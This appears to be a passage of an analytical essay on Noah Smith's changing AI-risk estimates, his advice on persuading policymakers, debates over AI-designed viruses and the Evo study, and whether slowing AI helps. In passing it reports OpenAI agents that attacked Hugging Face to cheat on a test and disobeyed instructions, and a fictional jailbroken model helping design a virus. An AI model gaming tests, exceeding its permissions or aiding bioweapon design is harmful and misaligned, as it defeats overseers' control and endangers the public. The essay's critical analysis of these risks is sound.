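The incident gives more support to Smith's second reason. OpenAI disclosed it, and Honigsbaum connects it with the calls for regulation that Amodei and other AI executives made that September. Those calls are the kind of response Smith predicted, though they are not yet regulation. A warning helps people respond to danger, but it is also evidence that the danger exists. Whether an incident should lower a person's P(doom) therefore depends on how much danger they had already assumed and how well they expect people to respond.

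### From 1% to 10%

Shapira announced that Smith's P(doom) had gone up tenfold. Smith agreed, but the increase applies to only one of the outcomes they discussed.

| What the estimate covers | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.1% | No new figure |
| Collapse of civilization | "Maybe" 1% | About 10% |
| Catastrophe from a godlike AI | Small | Almost unchanged |

Smith's old 0.1% and new 10% aren't directly comparable, because the first is for extinction and the second is mostly for a collapse that some people survive. Shapira suggested 5% for a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Smith wouldn't commit himself, because he didn't know whether the survivors could rebuild or would still have the metals and fossil fuels they'd need.

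The earlier 1% is also uncertain, because Smith gave it in retrospect, in March, as what his estimate for collapse "maybe would have been". When Shapira asked what he would have said about the new risk a year earlier, he first answered "probably about ten percent", which seemed to mean his estimate hadn't changed. He meant that he would have said 10% if someone had told him then how agents would turn out. His estimate rose partly because he learned something about agents and partly because he started thinking about a danger he had neglected, and the interview doesn't show how much each contributed.

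He also didn't say what period the 10% covers, although he spoke of having a clearer idea of AI "over the next twenty years or so". A 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, while over five years it would be about 2% a year and much more urgent.

Smith said he got the number by asking the best AI models for their estimates, which began at 1.5%. He then "badgered" them with reasons to expect doom until their estimates reached about 10%, and couldn't get them much higher. He took this as a sign that 10% was reasonable, or even low, since companies may train models not to say that AI will kill people.

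This is a weak method, because he pushed the models in only one direction. If he had spent as long arguing that viruses are hard to make and public health is strong, they might have settled below 1.5%. Chatbots often give way to a persistent user, so their final answers may reflect their training more than the risk. Before he pressed them, their answer was close to the 1% estimate he had just abandoned.

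He checked the result against the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where he saw one cluster of answers near zero and another near 10%. He concluded that "we at least better act as if the ten percenters are right". That is sensible advice about precautions, but not evidence that the ten-percenters are right. The survey's question also didn't cover a collapse that people might recover from. Smith has good reasons for raising his estimate, but he could have defended 3% about as well as 10%.

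### How to frighten a policymaker

Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky deserved some credit for having seen in 2023 that LLMs were a step toward agents. Smith argued that Yudkowsky and his followers had instead "massively raised P(Doom)", because they talked about little besides superintelligence and so made it harder to warn officials about anything. He said the first thing people in Washington ask him is whether he is "with the Yudkowsky people".

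Smith's complaint would hold even if Yudkowsky were right, because Smith believes that officials never take drastic action against something unlike anything they have seen. Before 2001, people had warned the US government for years that someone might fly planes into buildings, and it did nothing. On this view, the more clearly Yudkowsky explains superintelligence, the less likely anyone is to act. Smith advised deciding which policies would reduce the danger, then working out what would get officials to adopt them. He would start with the threat of terrorists using the agents that already exist, because Covid and terrorism are familiar, and bring up superintelligence only once that fear had taken hold.

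Shapira partly agreed. He said that if superintelligence were a fantasy and engineered viruses the real threat, it would be a shame that Yudkowsky's supporters talked about something more extreme. But he pointed out that some people in Washington do support MIRI's message, and that others agree but don't yet feel able to say so. He also thought it was hard to get good policy while almost everyone's P(doom) was far too low, so he preferred to argue directly that the risk was higher. He found it odd to take campaigning advice from someone who thought the danger was so much smaller. Smith replied that a 10% risk was already enough to justify drastic action, and that policy should move in the same direction whether the risk was his 10% or Shapira's 50%.

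Smith's plan has a problem that neither he nor Shapira fully raised. An official who fears bioterrorism might tighten the rules for laboratories and require AI companies to block dangerous requests. Those measures could save a great many lives but do almost nothing to stop a company from building superintelligence. Shapira would then have to start over with an official who thinks the AI problem is under control. Starting with bioterrorism helps him only if it leads to policies that also slow AI down, or if fearing bioterrorism really does make officials fear superintelligence too.

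Nine days after the interview, Smith gave AI companies much the same advice in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026). He compares them to a door-to-door salesman selling a microwave that paralyses its owners and has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race. He doesn't think the companies are pretending to be afraid. He argues that they keep building mainly because each believes someone worse will do it otherwise, and he sees no hope of a voluntary pause large enough to matter. He finds their warnings fairly rational when they come with a request for regulation, and considers it a bigger blunder to tell people that AI will make them economically useless. But he thinks the companies should talk about terrorists and a "super-Covid virus", because people won't believe in a murderous superintelligence until it is too late.

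The same post weakens his rule that nobody acts before a disaster. He recalls that some of the scientists who invented recombinant DNA feared it could wipe out humanity and pushed for regulation, and that researchers paused some risky work on viruses in the early 2010s. Both examples involve scientists rather than politicians, so he could still be right that Washington won't act before a disaster.

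The public was easier to reach than Smith had expected. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the company and OpenAI were racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His post had 170 million views by the time Smith wrote *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), which called that the week AI safety "hit the big time". Smith's own concern, that people would use AI to design biological weapons, still got attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed it before machines that escape control.

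Earlier events lend Smith some support. Fortune (2026) reports that public opinion had already turned against data centres in February and March, and that 77% of respondents in a recent poll were worried about rising electricity rates. Coxon may have found an audience partly because many people already had an ordinary reason to distrust the industry.

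## August to December 2026: engineered viruses and the debate over slowing AI

By August 2026 Smith had added detail to the scenario of a rejected teenager from his March interview. In *Here's how we're all going to die*, he imagines the boy asking a jailbroken Chinese LLM in 2029 to help him destroy humanity. The LLM designs viruses that spread around the world before anyone falls ill. About one person in ten survives, too few to keep civilization going.

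Smith puts the chance that terrorists using AI-designed viruses will end civilization at about 10%, and the chance that they will do "truly world-changing" damage at about 30%. The 10% matches his estimate from March, though it now covers only one cause. The 30% is new and presumably includes the 10%, which would leave about a 20% chance of a disaster that changes the world but doesn't end civilization. He says the numbers are off the top of his head, and again he gives no time frame.

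Smith had never found an apocalyptic story plausible before this one. He doubts that even a nuclear war would end civilization now. He ranks the danger from engineered viruses above climate change because it is nearer, more catastrophic and harder to know how to address. He thinks few people are working on it. Most commentators worry about jobs, and the best-known AI safety campaigners want to prevent superintelligence altogether.

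People have given Smith five main reasons not to panic about engineered viruses, and none of them reassures him. They say that AI will make vaccines to save us, that doomsday viruses don't occur in nature, that designing one is extremely hard, that terrorists don't have enough laboratory experience, and that it must be harder than he thinks because nobody has done it yet.

### Vaccines and the head start

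Smith objects to the first because work on a vaccine starts only once people are dying, which gives the virus a head start. Even if AI could design the vaccine within hours, people would still have to distribute the doses and get the public vaccinated, which took months with Covid.

If infections doubled every week, they would grow about 4,000-fold during a twelve-week vaccine rollout. Designing the vaccine in a day instead of a month would avoid four doublings, a factor of 16, but most of the delay would remain. Infections wouldn't keep doubling, because people would stay at home once their neighbours began to die. In Smith's story, people have no such warning because the virus infects most of them before it makes anyone ill. A vaccine would then do little, and patients would need antiviral drugs, which in the story reach only about 5% of humanity in time.

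If such a virus existed, Smith would be right about vaccines almost by definition. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who specializes in evolutionary engineering, has a more general reason to distrust vaccines. In *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* (2026), he argues that defences that usually work against "blind evolution" will fail against a competent attacker, who can see them and design around them.

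Esvelt's best evidence that anyone would build such weapons comes from the Soviet Union, which kept tens of thousands of researchers working on them for decades. The Soviet Union developed a smallpox weapon even though it couldn't fully control the weapon and using it would probably have harmed Soviet citizens too. Researchers later linked a 1971 smallpox outbreak in the town of Aralsk to a weapons test. But AI would have to replace most of the program's enormous staff before a teenager could do the same.

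### Does biology allow it?

The biologist Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses by computer and develops AI for designing proteins, thinks the virus Smith describes is close to impossible. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes Wilke's reply to Smith at length. Wilke accepts that someone may eventually do harm with an AI-designed agent, perhaps killing hundreds or a few thousand people. He is "quite confident" that an attack killing millions is not a worry for at least another few decades.

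He argues that viruses generally face a trade-off between killing and spreading. Common flu spreads easily because it infects the upper airways. Bird flu infects the lower lungs, so it makes people much sicker but spreads less easily. Nobody has done the basic science needed to combine bird flu's lethality with common flu's contagiousness. Wilke says that believing AI could work this out without long, expensive experiments is like religion.

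The trade-off is weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes viruses that evolved. Evolution favours viruses that spread, and killing people doesn't in itself help a virus. In *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), a joint post with the writer Ramez Naam on 4 December, Smith says that natural viruses kill us by accident, while a person with AI could deliberately make them kill. That answers the second reassurance, that nature has no doomsday viruses. It doesn't answer Wilke's flu example, which depends on where in the body a virus grows, because human anatomy is the same whatever an attacker intends.

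His point about missing science is harder to answer. Engineers have built aircraft that fly far faster than any bird, so design can beat evolution, but they crashed many aircraft first. The reviewer at Understanding AI made a similar objection to the story of Sable. Smith's argument requires either an AI that can predict what a new virus will do in people or an attacker with the time and facilities to find out.

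Wilke also thinks Covid was close to the worst a pandemic virus can be. It was deadly enough to kill many millions, but mild enough in most people that they kept spreading it. He doubts that an engineered virus could do more damage. If he is right, Smith's 10% is far too high, but his 30% is easier to defend, since a second Covid would arguably count as world-changing. Wilke's only argument against the 30% is his other claim, that nobody will be able to build such a virus for decades.

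### How far to trust the biologists

The virologist Angela Rasmussen shares Wilke's impatience. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026), she calls the scenarios popular in biosecurity "speculative historical fiction about pathogens" and says people usually turn to them when they have no evidence. She also says virologists work under institutional, national and sometimes international rules. Those rules make accidents in well-run laboratories less likely, but someone who intends to kill people can ignore them.

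In September, Esvelt asked such colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence" that nothing biological could bring down civilization. As Smith and Naam quote him, he concedes that most designs would fail, but warns that an attacker with enough "shots on goal" might need only one success. He adds that a scientist's failure to think of a way doesn't prove there is none, especially since a cautious person who found one would keep quiet. He takes as his model Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 after reading Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of practical atomic energy.

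This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't support a figure as high as 10%. We would expect cautious scientists to stay silent if they knew of a doomsday virus, but we would also expect silence if there were nothing to know. There may also be many forgotten experts who, unlike Rutherford, were right to dismiss an idea.

Smith replies in December that experts keep underestimating how fast AI improves. In an October interview, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and AI solved it weeks later. Smith admits that biology is not mathematics, and says that if it were, we would already be dead. But he also gives an example from biology, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median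 expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, said 2034, but AI had done it by April 2025.

The forecasters' five-year error should make anyone wary of Wilke's "few decades", but it doesn't show that a doomsday virus is close, because their forecast was about a test. Computers can check proofs and examiners can mark answers quickly, while the speed of biological processes in cells and animals limits the experiments Wilke has in mind. AI might run more of these experiments at once or choose them better, but Smith would need evidence that this is happening, and fast progress in mathematics doesn't provide it.

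### A test score and sixteen viruses

The Virology Capabilities Test measures practical knowledge that people can't easily look up. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange told Rob Wiblin, of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that a question may show a photograph of a dish or describe an experiment, and then ask about it. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

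This weakens the fourth reassurance, that terrorists lack laboratory experience, and Smith's earlier comparison of LLMs with search engines. In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok compares AI's help to having a tutor at hand while fixing a washing machine.

Still, a score doesn't show whether a beginner with an AI could make a weapon. The experts who averaged 22.1% do virology for a living, so the test clearly leaves out much of what the work requires, including steady hands, months of patience, and getting hold of materials without attracting attention. It also gives the AI a clear photograph or description of the problem, prepared by someone who understood it. A teenager would have to notice that an experiment had failed and work out what to tell the AI. A better test would have beginners do harmless laboratory work, half with AI and half without, and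 compare the results.

Troubleshooting also helps mainly with making something that already has a design. Smith's virus doesn't exist, so somebody would have to design it first. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate risk and AI-assisted design the gravest in the long term, although it thinks virus design already deserves some concern.

The best evidence about design comes from a study published in *Science* in the summer of 2026. Researchers used an AI model called Evo to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that attack bacteria. According to Schneier's *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (2026), the AI produced about 700,000 designs, starting from a well-known bacteriophage. The researchers made the 285 that looked most promising. Of these, 16 worked, and some of those killed *E. coli* more effectively than the original.

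AI can therefore design a working virus, and can improve on a natural one in a particular respect. That weakens the third reassurance, that design is extremely hard, but these viruses are still far from Smith's. According to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, the researchers designed them to infect bacteria rather than people. Zimmer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* that they tend to be very similar to natural species, and that scientists don't yet know whether Evo would do as well with other groups of viruses. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that the result was huge, but that it went beyond nature only in a "very narrow subdomain of biology".

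About 94% of the candidates failed, even though experts had chosen them. The researchers could tell which ones worked by watching bacteria die in a dish. Smith's teenager could only find out whether a virus would spread through humanity and kill everyone by releasing it, and if people noticed, he would not be able to try again.

The study is more worrying as a sign of how little prevents further work. Scientific American reports that Evo's training data excluded viruses that infect plants or animals, but that such precautions were largely voluntary and the model is open-source. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants several layers of defence in place before anyone proves that AI can help make a weapon. This is also the right answer to the fifth reassurance. The fact that nobody has made a weapon this way yet is some evidence that it is hard, but we would have the same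 evidence the day before somebody succeeded.

### Who would do it?

Bioterrorism is rare even though many people have the skills to attempt it. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the first thing to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". Most people don't want to commit it, and those who do usually lack the expertise, which AI could supply.

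Smith writes in December that there is "absolutely no shortage" of people who would tell AI to make hyper-deadly pathogens, and takes the recent wave of cyberattacks as a sign of this. Most hackers, though, want money or secrets and need their victims alive. His other example, Aafia Siddiqui, fits better. She is a scientist educated in the United States who had plans for a biological weapon and is serving an 86-year sentence. But she already had scientific training, and we can't infer from one would-be attacker how many others there are.

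In September Anthropic disclosed five cases of people using its AI in ways it said could support developing biological weapons. Kaelber (2026) writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the users hid which countries they were in while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Tabarrok says they were researchers and some of the work had links to a military. He says nobody knows whether they meant to build weapons, or how many similar users went unnoticed.

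These cases show that skilled people want AI's help with dangerous work, which partly supports Smith. But they fit Esvelt's story of the Soviet programme better than the one about the teenager, and the difference matters for policy. A government laboratory already has equipment and trained staff, so AI would mostly save it time. It also has more reason than a suicidal teenager to avoid a virus that would kill its own side.

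### September's alarm

Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* came out on 14 September, in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Smith wrote in the subtitle that "we need to make skeptics properly scared", and that China needed to be scared too. The events of that week fit poorly with his advice to Shapira in March, which was to start with terrorism because officials don't act on unfamiliar dangers.

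Coxon had started with superintelligence, and politicians took up the issue. Smith reports that Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk and that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences. Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down together, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who between them have led three of the largest AI developers, quickly agreed.

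But other insiders had given much the same warning with far less effect. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google over safety fears in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. Smith isn't sure why Coxon's warning had more effect. He suggests it may have helped that AI had solved a famous math problem, or that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Amodei said he had grown more worried because of that attack and the prospect of AI that improves itself without human help.

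The timing therefore supports Smith's view that people respond after a smaller incident, but not his view of which fear to raise first. The incident involved agents that disobeyed their instructions, which is closer to the takeover Yudkowsky fears than to a terrorist using an obedient AI, so people who had heard Yudkowsky's warnings may have understood it more readily. If so, years of talk about superintelligence had made the public more receptive to the warning rather than less.

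The response shows that warnings about superintelligence can get attention in Washington, but Smith could still be right that they won't lead to strong measures before a disaster. Donald Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown when Smith wrote, and Sanders's bill has not become law.

Smith has good reason to bring in China, because the teenager in his August story uses a Chinese model and a slowdown that covered only American companies might not stop him. Smith's focus on engineered viruses could also help persuade China to take part. Chinese officials might suspect that American talk of superintelligence was an attempt to hold back a rival, but a plague would threaten both countries, whoever started it.

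### When slowing down helps

Amodei and others want to slow AI down partly to avoid an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, published on 20 November, Smith (2026) argues that this is the wrong way to frame the debate. He thinks slowing AI helps if progress is steady but not if it is sudden.

He cites evidence for and against a coming explosion. Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of AI research, that each improvement speeds up research by less than the last, and that further progress will need exponentially more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has accelerated, but that each step costs more than the last. On the other side, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, attributes perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, although its estimate relies on data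 that outsiders can't see. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve abruptly at AI research, as it did at mathematics because it could practise on problems with answers a machine can check.

A numerical example makes Smith's claim about slowing AI easier to judge. Suppose society needs six years to build good defences against engineered viruses, and steady progress would bring a dangerous AI in four. Halving the pace of AI would delay the danger to year eight, so the defences would be ready two years before it. Now suppose an intelligence explosion would begin in year two and produce the dangerous AI within weeks. Halving the pace would delay the explosion only to year four, two years before the defences were ready.

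Smith's rule is right about modest slowdowns but too pessimistic about severe ones. A slowdown adds less time to build defences when progress is sudden, as he thinks, but it still adds some. At a third of the original pace, the explosion would begin in year six, just as the defences were finished. Companies could also stop before an explosion started, if they could tell when one was close.

The danger Smith fears most requires only steady progress in AI. In December he wrote that we should plan for what AI will be able to do by the time society has a robust defence. His own argument about vaccines is a reason to think that slowing AI would favour the defenders. The attacker in his story lacks skill, which AI can supply. Defenders also need trucks, factories and cleaner indoor air, which better AI can't provide overnight. A slowdown would delay some useful medicines, and it would do nothing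 about capable models that people can already download and run.
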